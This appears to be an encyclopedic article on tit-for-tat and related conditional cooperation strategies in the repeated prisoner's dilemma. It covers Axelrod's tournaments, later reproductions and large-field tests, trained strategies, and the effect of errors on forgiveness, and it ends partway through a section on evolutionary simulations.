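# Tit-for-tat and other conditional cooperation strategies as design targets for learned agents

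## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the strategies that reciprocate

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the same two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and it became the textbook example of conditional cooperation, or reciprocity. This means cooperating with partners who cooperate and withholding cooperation from those who do not.

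The repeated prisoner's dilemma matters in practice to people who build artificial agents, because an agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit, while one that never cooperates loses the gains from working with willing partners. Tit-for-tat largely avoids both problems and only has to remember the other player's last move.

### The payoffs

In each round both players pick a move without knowing the other's. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, which is 3 points. If both defect, each gets the punishment P, 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T, 5 points, and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker's payoff", which is 0. Other numbers will do as long as they meet two conditions:

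T > R > P > S  and  2R > T + S

The ordering of the payoffs creates the dilemma. If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting is better either way, and the partner can reason identically, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The other condition ensures that two players can't do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, players who take turns get 5 points each every two rounds, while players who cooperate steadily get 6.

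Axelrod gives the example of two industrial countries with barriers to each other's exports. Each is better off keeping its own barriers whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither had any. The two sides' payoffs need not be equal or even measured in comparable units. The players don't need to reason either, since habits, standard procedures and the inherited chemical responses of bacteria all count as strategies. This is why the framework carries over so easily to software.

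### What repetition changes

When players expect to meet again, each can respond later to the other's move, so a player who gains by defecting now may lose more in future rounds. This works only if the players do not know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in the last round because no later round can be affected. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

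When players don't know which round will be the last, whether cooperation is the better choice depends on how much future payoffs count. Axelrod writes w for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is below 1 because players care less about later payoffs and because the relationship may end. One point in every round is then worth 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 that is 10 points, so steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat player, at 3 points per round, is worth 30. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a discounted total of 14.

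With the payoffs used here, no strategy does better against tit-for-tat than cooperating with it once w reaches 2/3. Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, so if any strategy can exploit it, the best one repeats a pattern of at most two moves: always defecting, or alternating between defecting and cooperating. Constant defection gains nothing over cooperation once w reaches (T − R)/(T − P), here 1/2. Alternation gains nothing once w reaches (T − R)/(R − S), here 2/3.

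No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including tit-for-tat, is best against every partner. The best reply to a partner who always defects is to defect every time. But if the future matters enough, a player should never defect against a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and then always defects. A player who does not know which of these partners it has cannot choose one strategy that is best against both.

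### The strategies

Besides tit-for-tat, three other conditional strategies recur in the research on learned agents.

- **Generous tit-for-tat** behaves like tit-for-tat except that it answers a defection with cooperation at some fixed probability. The generosity is a remedy for errors, which can lock two strict tit-for-tat players into retaliation.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift**, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S).
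- **Grim trigger** cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for ever.

All of them are memory-one strategies, meaning that each strategy's next move, or its probability of cooperating, depends only on both players' moves in the previous round. The table compares them with constant defection. C means cooperate and D means defect.

| Strategy | Opening move | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
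|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Generous tit-for-tat | C | C | D, sometimes C | C | D, sometimes C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |

The first four strategies all start by cooperating and keep cooperating with one another as long as none defects by mistake. They differ in how they respond to a defection.

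Games in Axelrod's first tournament lasted 200 rounds. Over that length, two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 600 points each, while two constant defectors earn 200 each. When tit-for-tat meets a constant defector, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the remaining 199, for a total of 199. The defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 204. An unconditional cooperator would score 0 against the defector's 1,000. Win-stay, lose-shift does worse than tit-for-tat against a constant defector because mutual defection is a bad payoff, so it returns to cooperation every second round. It ends with 100 points to the defector's 600.

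At these payoffs, tit-for-tat can never fall more than 5 points behind its partner, however long the game. The gap between their scores changes only when one player defects alone, and each such round changes it by T − S, or 5 points. Tit-for-tat defects only in the round after its partner does, so the two finish with the same number of defections unless the partner defects in the last round, when tit-for-tat can no longer respond. A partner who cooperates for 199 rounds and defects in the 200th finishes with 602 points to tit-for-tat's 597.

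Tit-for-tat never outscores the other player in a match. According to Axelrod, it wins tournaments by drawing out behaviour that lets both players do well, and it accumulates its points across many partners. It also passes up easy gains, earning 600 points against an unconditional cooperator when a constant defector would earn 1,000.

### Four properties

Axelrod traced the strategy's success to a combination of four properties, and they have since served as a specification for people who design agents.

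A *nice* strategy is never the first to defect. A *retaliatory* strategy answers an unprovoked defection immediately, which keeps a partner from defecting more and more often. A *forgiving* strategy is willing to cooperate again after the partner has defected. Grim trigger is nice and retaliatory but not forgiving, so one trial defection ends cooperation permanently, even with a partner who would have returned to it. Unconditional cooperation is nice and forgiving, but it can't deter defection because it never retaliates.

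The remaining property is being *clear*, which means that the partner can work out how the strategy responds to its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player profits from the partner's cooperation, and the partner has a reason to cooperate only if it can tell that its cooperation will be returned. A strategy so intricate that it looks random gives the partner no such reason. In chess, by contrast, it helps to keep the opponent guessing, because a player gains from the opponent's mistakes. Designers can easily overlook clarity because it depends on the partner's ability to infer the strategy as much as on the strategy itself.

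### Before the tournaments

People played the repeated prisoner's dilemma before tit-for-tat became famous. In January 1950, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation had two people play a version with unequal payoffs 100 times for pennies. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, the players earned 40 and 65 cents. Constant defection by both would have earned them nothing and 50 cents, and constant cooperation 50 cents and a dollar. They cooperated 68 and 78 times, according to Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*. Together, the earnings and these counts imply 60 rounds of joint cooperation and 14 of joint defection.

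Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The mathematician John Nash, who had introduced that idea, objected that they had run one long game in which each player could react to the other's moves. He observed that when the stopping point is indeterminate, it is an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. Nash was also surprised by how much money the players had failed to win, and wrote that "one would have thought them more rational."

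Researchers ran many more experiments over the next decades but did not settle how people behave. Some early experimenters found so little cooperation that they rejected game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's conjecture that reasonable people cooperate when the game repeats. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reported more cooperation and attributed the disagreement to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. At the University of Michigan, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah studied long runs of the game and published their results as a book in 1965. Rapoport later entered tit-for-tat in both of Axelrod's tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a count of more than a thousand articles on the game from the 1960s and 1970s.

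The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that natural selection can favour helping an unrelated animal when the help lowers the giver's fitness less than it raises the receiver's, and the receiver is likely to help in return. His argument requires that animals can recognise cheats and stop helping them.

Axelrod thought this research did not show how to play the game well, because most laboratory subjects were seeing the formal game for the first time and theorists tended to study variants that removed the dilemma. Experimenters already knew that tit-for-tat drew a fair amount of cooperation from human partners, but nobody had tested it against a field of strategies written by people who understood the problem until Axelrod ran his tournaments.

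### Agents that learn

The tournament entrants wrote their strategies by hand, whereas a learned agent gets its behaviour from training on rewards or data. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. Tit-for-tat is itself a very short policy. Training also requires a partner, and the most convenient one is often a copy of the agent. Learning against copies is called self-play.

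Anyone who wants learned agents to reciprocate needs to ask whether reciprocity arises when each agent trains only for its own reward and, if it does not, whether designers should build it in.

Well before the modern experiments, Axelrod noticed that entries in his tournaments often did badly when they tried to maximise their own score while treating the partner as a fixed part of the environment. A partner in this game reacts to a player's choices, unlike the clouds, which do not react to someone's decision to carry an umbrella. A naive learner makes the same mistake in training, improving its own reward as if the partner's behaviour were fixed. When two naive learners train together, each changes in response to the other, but neither accounts for its own effect on how the other changes.

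Learning can also settle on mutual defection. If the partner always defects, an agent scores one point less in each round it cooperates and gets nothing in return. An agent needs some memory of past play to reciprocate, but memory doesn't ensure that self-play will find reciprocity. Adding memory leaves the all-defect equilibrium intact, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*.

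Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that tit-for-tat is a good strategy to build into an agent when the designer controls only one of the two players. It is simple to explain, and a partner facing someone committed to it does best by cooperating. Axelrod warns, however, that cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. Two firms that both keep prices high, for example, are cooperating in the game's sense, at their customers' expense. An agent that reliably reciprocates may cooperate in cases like this too.

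### When cooperation takes many actions

A designer who has chosen tit-for-tat still has to define what counts as cooperation and defection in the agent's task. In the standard game, the moves are already labeled. Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues, including Rapoport, remarked in 1965 that the conventional experiment lets each player make only a completely cooperative or a completely defecting response. Few tasks outside the laboratory offer just these two choices.

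Researchers usually model richer tasks as Markov games, which have a state, such as the positions of two players on a board, and a set of actions for each player. The current state and both players' actions determine the probability of each next state, and each player receives a reward at every step. In these games, cooperation and defection are sequences of actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of the two players' rewards. They call the game a social dilemma when no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium, so a partner can always exploit a player who commits to cooperating.

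Their game Coins is a case where copying fails. Two players move around a five-by-five grid where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. Taking a partner's coin therefore lowers the joint total by 1, so cooperating means leaving those coins alone.

If the partner steps left, it may be heading for its own coin or for someone else's, and the step looks the same in both cases. An agent that copied the step literally would also move left, but from a different square and towards different coins, so its move might have nothing to do with reciprocity. Waiting until the partner takes someone else's coin removes the ambiguity, but there may then be no coin of the partner's colour on the board to take in return, and reaching one could require several moves. Once the coin has gone, the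 positions alone also do not show who took it. To reciprocate, an agent therefore has to remember what its partner did, judge what those steps amounted to, and have a course of action ready in reply.

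## Computer tournaments: how tit-for-tat won and how far the result holds

### The first tournament

For his first tournament, Axelrod asked game theorists to write programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself, and against a program that cooperated or defected at random with equal probability. Axelrod ran this round robin five times and ranked the programs by average points per game.

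Tit-for-tat, the simplest program in the field, came first with 504 points. Most entrants had read about a preliminary tournament in which it finished second, and many submitted more elaborate versions of it. None of these did as well as the original.

The top eight programs were all nice, in the slightly relaxed sense that they never defected first before the last few rounds, and none of the others were. The nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points each when they played each other, and there were enough of them for these games to raise all their averages.

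Since the nice programs scored about the same against one another, their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs, mostly two that Axelrod called kingmakers, neither of which did well itself. The more important one, Downing, kept a running estimate of how likely its partner was to cooperate after Downing cooperated, and how likely after Downing defected. If the two estimates were close, the partner didn't seem to react to Downing's choices, so Downing defected to get more points. If the partner cooperated mainly in return for cooperation, Downing cooperated too. But it started by assuming that both probabilities were one half, which made it defect in the first two rounds, and its games with most nice programs got worse from there. Only tit-for-tat and the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, reacted in a way that led Downing to estimate that it would score more by cooperating.

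The other kingmaker was Graaskamp. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score for every pair of programs, so anyone can check how much the two kingmakers mattered. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) Adding up the paper's figures for the eight nice entries gives these totals.

| Entry, in order of finish | Against the eight nice entries, itself included | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Against the other five programs | Average per game |
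|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 4,790 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 | 504 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 4,793 | 601 | 310 | 1,803 | 500 |
| Nydegger | 4,790 | 158 | 433 | 1,907 | 486 |
| Grofman | 4,789 | 309 | 376 | 1,763 | 482 |
| Shubik | 4,790 | 271 | 348 | 1,802 | 481 |
| "S&R" | 4,794 | 200 | 319 | 1,853 | 478 |
| Friedman | 4,790 | 207 | 307 | 1,798 | 473 |
| Davis | 4,790 | 194 | 307 | 1,786 | 472 |

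Tit-for-tat scored 1,194 points against the two kingmakers, Downing and Graaskamp. The runner-up scored 911, and no other nice entry scored more than 685. Against the remaining five programs, tit-for-tat did worse than all seven of its nice rivals. For instance, it earned only 441 points against the random player because it kept returning to cooperation, which that player never rewarded. Friedman, which plays grim trigger, soon began defecting permanently against the random player and earned 598. Without Downing and Graaskamp in the tournament, tit-for-tat would have finished last of the eight nice entries.

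### How Axelrod read the rankings

The gap between the nice entries and the rest is strong evidence that niceness helped. The evidence that forgiveness helped is weaker and comes from particular programs. Grim trigger, the least forgiving of the nice entries, finished seventh. Joss, which came twelfth, played tit-for-tat except that it defected one time in ten after its partner had cooperated.

Axelrod traces the effect of this small change in a game between the two. Joss defected without provocation in round 6. Tit-for-tat retaliated in round 7, Joss retaliated in round 8, and the two kept alternating defections. In round 25 Joss made another unprovoked defection, in the same round as one of tit-for-tat's retaliations. From then on each copied the other's defection, and both defected until the end. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, while steady cooperation would have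 given each 600.

The entrants had considered the immediate gain from a defection, and many had considered the partner's retaliation. They often missed that their own program would then retaliate in turn. Axelrod concluded that even experts were "too competitive for their own good".

He also found three programs that would have beaten tit-for-tat in this field. One was the sample program he had sent to prospective entrants to show the format. It defected only after the other player had defected twice in a row, a rule called tit-for-two-tats, and anyone who had submitted it would have won. Another was Look Ahead, the winner of the preliminary tournament, which borrowed its method from chess programs. The third was Downing with a more optimistic starting assumption, which would have moved it from tenth place to first by a large margin.

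Downing's games also show the value of retaliation and clarity. Downing exploited any partner whose moves didn't seem to depend on its own, so a program had to retaliate in a pattern that showed up in Downing's estimates.

### The second tournament

Axelrod then circulated his analysis and invited new entries. He received 62 programs from six countries, most of them written by computer hobbyists, and the random player brought the field to 63. Tit-for-tat won again, as he reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

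The main change was to the length of the games. Entrants to the first tournament knew which round would be the last. For the second tournament, Axelrod announced only that each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes the median length 200. In practice he drew five lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair. He listed four of them, 63, 77, 151 and 308, and gave the average as 151. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, infer from this that the fifth was 156.

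Tit-for-tat won again against four times as many programs, but the second tournament was not an independent replication because its entrants had read that tit-for-tat won the first and why. According to Knight and colleagues, many of them therefore wrote programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with programs like it. The average rate of cooperation was 75%, and only the programs at the very bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. These conditions were close to ideal for tit-for-tat, which earns its points by cooperating with cooperators.

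The field was also less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod found that a linear model using a program's scores against just five of the entries accounted for about 98% of the variation in average scores. Knight and colleagues got 96% when they fitted the same kind of model to their own reruns.

### Running the old code again

No code from the first tournament survives. The University of Michigan still hosts the Fortran code for the strategies entered in the second, but not the final program Axelrod used to run them. Knight and colleagues got the strategies to compile with modern software and connected them to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for such tournaments. They changed as little as possible, since the code is the only remaining description of several entries. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times.

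Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. The runs differ only because some of the programs choose at random. Axelrod's published result is one such run, so he had more than a one-in-three chance of getting a different winner. Tit-for-tat's average score was also only slightly higher, at 2.878 points per round compared with 2.861 for Borufsen's program.

Borufsen's program normally plays much like tit-for-tat, but it has extra rules for escaping alternating defection and mutual defection, the two traps that caught Joss. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often its partner has cooperated and starts defecting if the partner looks random or mostly hostile. If it had come first in 1980, researchers might have drawn a different lesson about simplicity.

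Most other entries finished within a few places of their original rank. Champion was the one large exception near the top, coming second in 1980 and twelfth in the reproduction. Its code never set one of its counters to zero, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected this error but can't say whether it affected the original result.

They also tested whether tit-for-tat would still have won if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 strategies from the library and tried every way of adding one, two, three or four of them, which made nearly 79 million tournaments. Tit-for-tat won 85% of the tournaments with one addition, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. It therefore usually wins when a few strategies are added to this field, although the original programs still make up about 94% of the entrants even with four additions.

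### Other formats, scores and payoffs

A round robin measures a program's average score against one set of partners. Rapoport and colleagues argue that Axelrod never justified using this format or his scoring rule, and that both helped tit-for-tat.

To test the format, they turned the first tournament into a two-stage event. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, held a round robin in each group and put the three winners into a final. Using the original scores, they worked through all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but it won the event in only 11.0%. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30.0% and S&R won 24.8%. When they matched only the eight nice programs against each other, S&R came first and tit-for-tat tied for last.

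The finals were extremely close, however. In one reported example, the winner and both losers finished within a single point. Such margins apparently came from programs using their knowledge of the game's length to defect just before the end. Against tit-for-tat, the two most successful programs each earned 600 points to its 595, exactly the totals that result from 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, a defection by the program alone in round 199 and a joint defection in round 200. Axelrod's second tournament took that knowledge away, so the two-stage result is little evidence about games that end unpredictably. It does confirm that tit-for-tat's lead in the first tournament depended on the kingmakers, which rarely survived the group stage.

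Ranking the programs by matches won instead of points changes the order. Tit-for-tat won no matches and came last, while Feld's program, eleventh on points, won 12 matches. Across the field, the correlation between the two rankings was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. Rapoport and colleagues found a clearly negative correlation, −0.45, in a 2004 tournament of more than 220 programs.

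Counting wins, as most sports do, rewards the wrong thing in the prisoner's dilemma. A program that always defects can't lose a match, because it scores at least as much as its partner in every round. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a field of 176 strategies in which the constant defector beat about 162 of its 175 opponents but was not among the 15 highest scorers. Someone building an agent to gain from cooperation has little reason to care how many partners it outscores.

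Their objection to total points is harder to dismiss. A program's rank depends on what happens in other pairs' games, and those games are irrelevant to an agent with one particular partner. Total points are a sensible measure for a designer who doesn't know which partner the agent will get, but only if the tournament's entrants resemble the partners it will meet. Axelrod's entrants came from the people who replied, and nobody chose them to represent any wider group.

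The payoffs could matter too. Rapoport and colleagues suggest trying T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200, which still satisfies the conditions for a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat would then lose 200 points whenever it cooperated and its opponent defected, as much as it earns from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation. They conjecture that tit-for-tat might not win with these payoffs, but they did not run the tournament. They cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

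### Larger and noisier fields

The library that made the reproduction possible also lets researchers run tournaments with much more varied strategies, and tit-for-tat does less well in them. Knight and colleagues first added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, including extortion strategies, which make cooperation the partner's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. A generous relative of the extortion strategies came first, Borufsen's program second, generous tit-for-tat third and tit-for-tat fourth. The extortion family was scattered through the ranking.

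They then entered every program in the library, for a field of 272. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the 1980 entries. Of the 15 programs above it, 11 were trained and four were written by hand. The best of the hand-written programs was Omega TFT, which came third. It is a version of tit-for-tat with added rules for breaking out of cycles of retaliation.

Noise hurts tit-for-tat because the strategy retaliates against accidental defections. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, the average cooperation rate among the original 63 programs fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat lost its lead and finished behind Borufsen's program, which came tenth. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a little unfair, because the entrants would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors. Even so, some of the elaborate programs from 1980 did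 well, and the added complexity that had been of little use in the original tournament helped them handle noise. In the full library field, the best of them came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) varied the competitors most, in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew random groups of 3 to 195 strategies and ran four tournaments with each group: a standard one, one with noise, one that could end after any round, and one with both. No strategy did well in all four types across the roughly 45,600 tournaments. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier paper on the same data, reports that tit-for-tat's median finish in standard tournaments was about a third of the way down the ranking, a respectable result for a rule that remembers only one round.

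With so many fields, Glynatsi and colleagues could check which properties go with success in general. Their results bear on Axelrod's advice as follows.

- **Niceness** holds up when there is no noise or when games are long. In short games it loses its value. Glynatsi and Knight found that when the chance of ending after each round could be anything from 0 to 1, constant defection was among the most successful strategies. This fits the theory, since in most of those games the future counted for too little to support cooperation.
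- **Retaliation and forgiveness** both matter, but the right mixture depends on the setting. Winners typically cooperated about half the time after a partner had defected against them, where tit-for-tat never does. They were more generous when there was noise and less so when games were short.
- **Simplicity** is unnecessary. Axelrod had advised entrants not to be too clever, and many of the best strategies in these fields are complicated.
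- **Lack of envy**, meaning indifference to whether the partner earns more, does not hold up either. The winners were "a little bit envious".

Glynatsi and colleagues measured envy by how closely a strategy's play resembled the family that includes extortion, but the strategies in that family rarely did well, because they try to exploit everybody. The successful strategies seem to have been selective, cooperating with strong partners and taking advantage of weak ones. The researchers did not record individual matches in this dataset, so they base this explanation on the match records of Harper and colleagues. Some of the extra points come from exploiting partners who fail to defend themselves, which an agent meant to cooperate with people probably shouldn't do.

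The evidence on generosity is also more mixed than the list suggests. In a regression across all the strategies, those that cooperated more often after a partner's lone defection tended to finish lower, even with noise. The case for generosity is based only on the winners.

Glynatsi and colleagues found that in most tournament types, winners cooperated about as often as the average entrant, which Axelrod did not anticipate. They think this may explain tit-for-tat's early success, because a program that copies its partner's moves cooperates about as often as the partner does. It may also explain why tit-for-two-tats, which would have won in 1979, does poorly in their tournaments, where it tolerates too many defections. But matching the average can't be enough to win, because a program that cooperated at random at the average rate would also match it without giving its partners any reason to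 cooperate.

Programs in a tournament can also collude. The 2004 tournament allowed multiple entries per person, and a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise one another and worked together to raise the score of one of them. Southampton took the top three places, as Glynatsi and Knight recount. Critics objected that this broke the spirit of a game in which the players cannot communicate. The collusion also makes the negative correlation between points and wins in that tournament hard to interpret, since more than a quarter of the field was not playing for its own score.

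Similar behaviour can appear without a team planning it. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) trained strategies to take over a population by replacing their rivals. Some of these strategies developed a "handshake", a sequence of moves by which copies recognise each other, and used it to resist invaders. The best invaders were strategies trained to maximise their own payoff.

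### Entrants that were trained

The strongest entries in these large tournaments come from Harper and colleagues, who designed strategies by automated search rather than by hand. They began with general forms that can express many strategies. The simplest is a lookup table that gives a move for each of the 64 combinations of the partner's first two moves, the partner's last two moves and the player's own last two moves. They also used small neural networks and machines with a handful of internal states.

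The researchers mostly used an evolutionary algorithm to fill in the details of each strategy. It starts with 40 versions of a strategy, plays each one many times against the strategies in the library, keeps the 10 best, and makes new versions by altering and recombining them. By default, it runs for 500 generations. The researchers call this reinforcement learning, although it selects whole strategies by their scores and doesn't adjust an agent after each reward.

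They then entered the resulting strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The top 11 places by median score all went to strategies trained to maximise their own points. The lookup table came first with an average of 2.955 points per round. The best hand-written program, DBS, which analyses its partner's behaviour as it plays, averaged 2.857, or about 20 points less over a full match. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 tournaments.

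The top three strategies never defected first. They settled into cooperation with other strong strategies and retaliated quickly against weaker ones that defected. So a search that rewarded only a strategy's own score produced strategies with two of Axelrod's four properties, niceness and retaliation. Harper and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because several of the opponents punish defection harshly.

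The search did not rediscover tit-for-tat, however. When the researchers restricted the lookup table to the previous round, training produced grim trigger. When they allowed probabilities instead of fixed moves, it produced a memory-one strategy that is generous in one place and unforgiving in another:

| Previous round | Tit-for-tat's chance of cooperating | Trained strategy's chance of cooperating |
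|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 52% |
| Only the player defected | 100% | 0% |
| Both defected | 0% | 12% |

In the third row, tit-for-tat has just punished a partner who has gone back to cooperating, so it cooperates again. The trained strategy keeps defecting at that point, although it lets about half of all lone defections go unpunished. It still outscored every hand-written entry, including DBS.

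With 5% noise, the ranking changed. DBS, designed to cope with errors, won about three-quarters of the tournaments, and two strategies trained with noise usually came second and third. One of these also finished fifth in the noiseless tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues similarly found that, among randomly chosen entrants, strategies trained or designed for noise tended to do well across more kinds of tournament.

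The trained strategies had a clear advantage over their rivals because they had practised against many of the programs they later met. The overlap was incomplete, since most of them trained on an earlier version of the library that lacked DBS and several other opponents. Their success in the random fields shows that they don't depend on one exact line-up, but those fields came from the same library. Harper and colleagues expect the best settings to change with the pool of opponents. That pool did not change in response to the strategies being trained, whereas in self-play an agent's partner changes whenever the agent does.

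## Mathematical and evolutionary models: errors, generosity and stability

Tournament rankings depend on which strategies enter. Mathematical models avoid this by either testing a strategy against every possible partner or letting the mix of strategies in a population change as successful ones spread. Both approaches show that tit-for-tat handles mistakes poorly. They also give exact limits on how much a strategy can forgive before partners can exploit it.

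### What one mistake does

Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Alice and Bob, have been cooperating, and Alice defects by accident in round 10. In round 11 Bob copies her defection while Alice copies his cooperation. They keep swapping roles each round, so each earns 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 instead of 3, and nothing in the strategy ends the alternation.

Only another mistake can end the alternation between cooperation and defection, and that mistake is as likely to make things worse as better. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until a further mistake starts the alternation again.

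When accidents turn cooperation into defection as often as the reverse, the pair leaves each steady pattern for alternation at the same rate as it leaves alternation. In the long run it spends half its time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The average payoff is

½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

In the long run, two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes earn the same as two players who choose their moves by tossing coins. This holds at any error rate, so making mistakes rarer only delays the damage. With a 1% chance of error per move, the first mistake arrives after about 50 rounds on average, and two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating average about 2.46 points per round over a 200-round match. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically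 at arbitrarily low noise levels".

The long-run average of 2.25 depends on players sometimes cooperating by accident as well as defecting by accident. If they only ever defect by accident, they can't leave mutual defection once they reach it, and the average falls to 1. An agent that has to complete a long sequence of actions to cooperate may be closer to this case, since it can probably fail to cooperate more easily than it can cooperate by accident.

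### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat recovers from mistakes by forgiving each defection with probability q. More forgiveness ends retaliation sooner but also reduces the partner's penalty for defecting. The greatest safe value of q is the highest at which a partner still can't gain by defecting. In a long game where later rounds count as much as early ones, a partner faces two temptations to defect.

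The first is to defect once and then cooperate again. The defection gains T − R immediately. In the next round, generous tit-for-tat retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the returning cooperator then gets S instead of R. Defecting once doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

The other temptation is to defect in every round. The defector then gets T whenever generous tit-for-tat forgives and P whenever it doesn't, which is no better than steady cooperation if

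qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so the highest safe probability of forgiving a defection is 1/3. Within both limits, no more complicated plan earns the partner more than steady cooperation. Generous tit-for-tat looks only at the partner's last move, and Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) prove in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that the best reply to such a strategy can always be a fixed rule based only on the partner's own last move. The only such rules are steady cooperation, steady defection and alternation, and alternation repeats the first temptation, so the first limit already covers it.

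The table shows the effects of different amounts of forgiveness. The second column assumes a 1% error rate, and the last two assume no errors. Without errors, a partner who cooperates throughout earns 3.

| Forgiveness (q) | Average between two copies, 1% errors | What an alternating partner earns | What a constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
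| 1/3 | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |

At q = 1/3, an accidental defection leads to two further defections on average before cooperation returns. Each player therefore cooperates in about 97% of rounds and earns about 2.97. Even forgiving one defection in ten recovers nearly nine-tenths of what tit-for-tat loses to errors.

A designer has good reason to keep the probability of forgiving a defection somewhat below one third. At exactly one third, an alternating partner earns the same 3 points as a cooperator but leaves generous tit-for-tat with only 2.17. The limit also falls if the future counts for less than the present. When w, the weight of the next round, is 0.9, the safe maximum is about 0.26. At w = 2/3 it is zero, which leaves only strict tit-for-tat.

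According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, Molander showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage from errors without exposing the player to exploitation, and arrived at a level of one third by trial and error. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund then asked whether evolution would lead a population to such generosity.

### Tit-for-tat as a stepping stone

The lecture notes *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies* describe the simulation that Nowak and Sigmund published in *Nature* in 1992. Nowak and Sigmund drew 100 strategies at random, each defined by its chances of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Every strategy began with an equal share of the population. In each generation, they multiplied each strategy's share by its average score against the current population, then rescaled the shares to add up to one.

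Most such populations ended in constant defection. The result changed when the researchers made tit-for-tat as little as 1% of the starting population. Constant defectors still spread first, by exploiting strategies that cooperated too readily. After about 100 generations they had nearly wiped out their victims and mostly met one another, earning 1 point per round. The few remaining tit-for-tat players cooperated among themselves and lost little to defectors, so their numbers began to grow. By about generation 300, more generous strategies had replaced tit-for-tat because they wasted fewer rounds on retaliation after errors.

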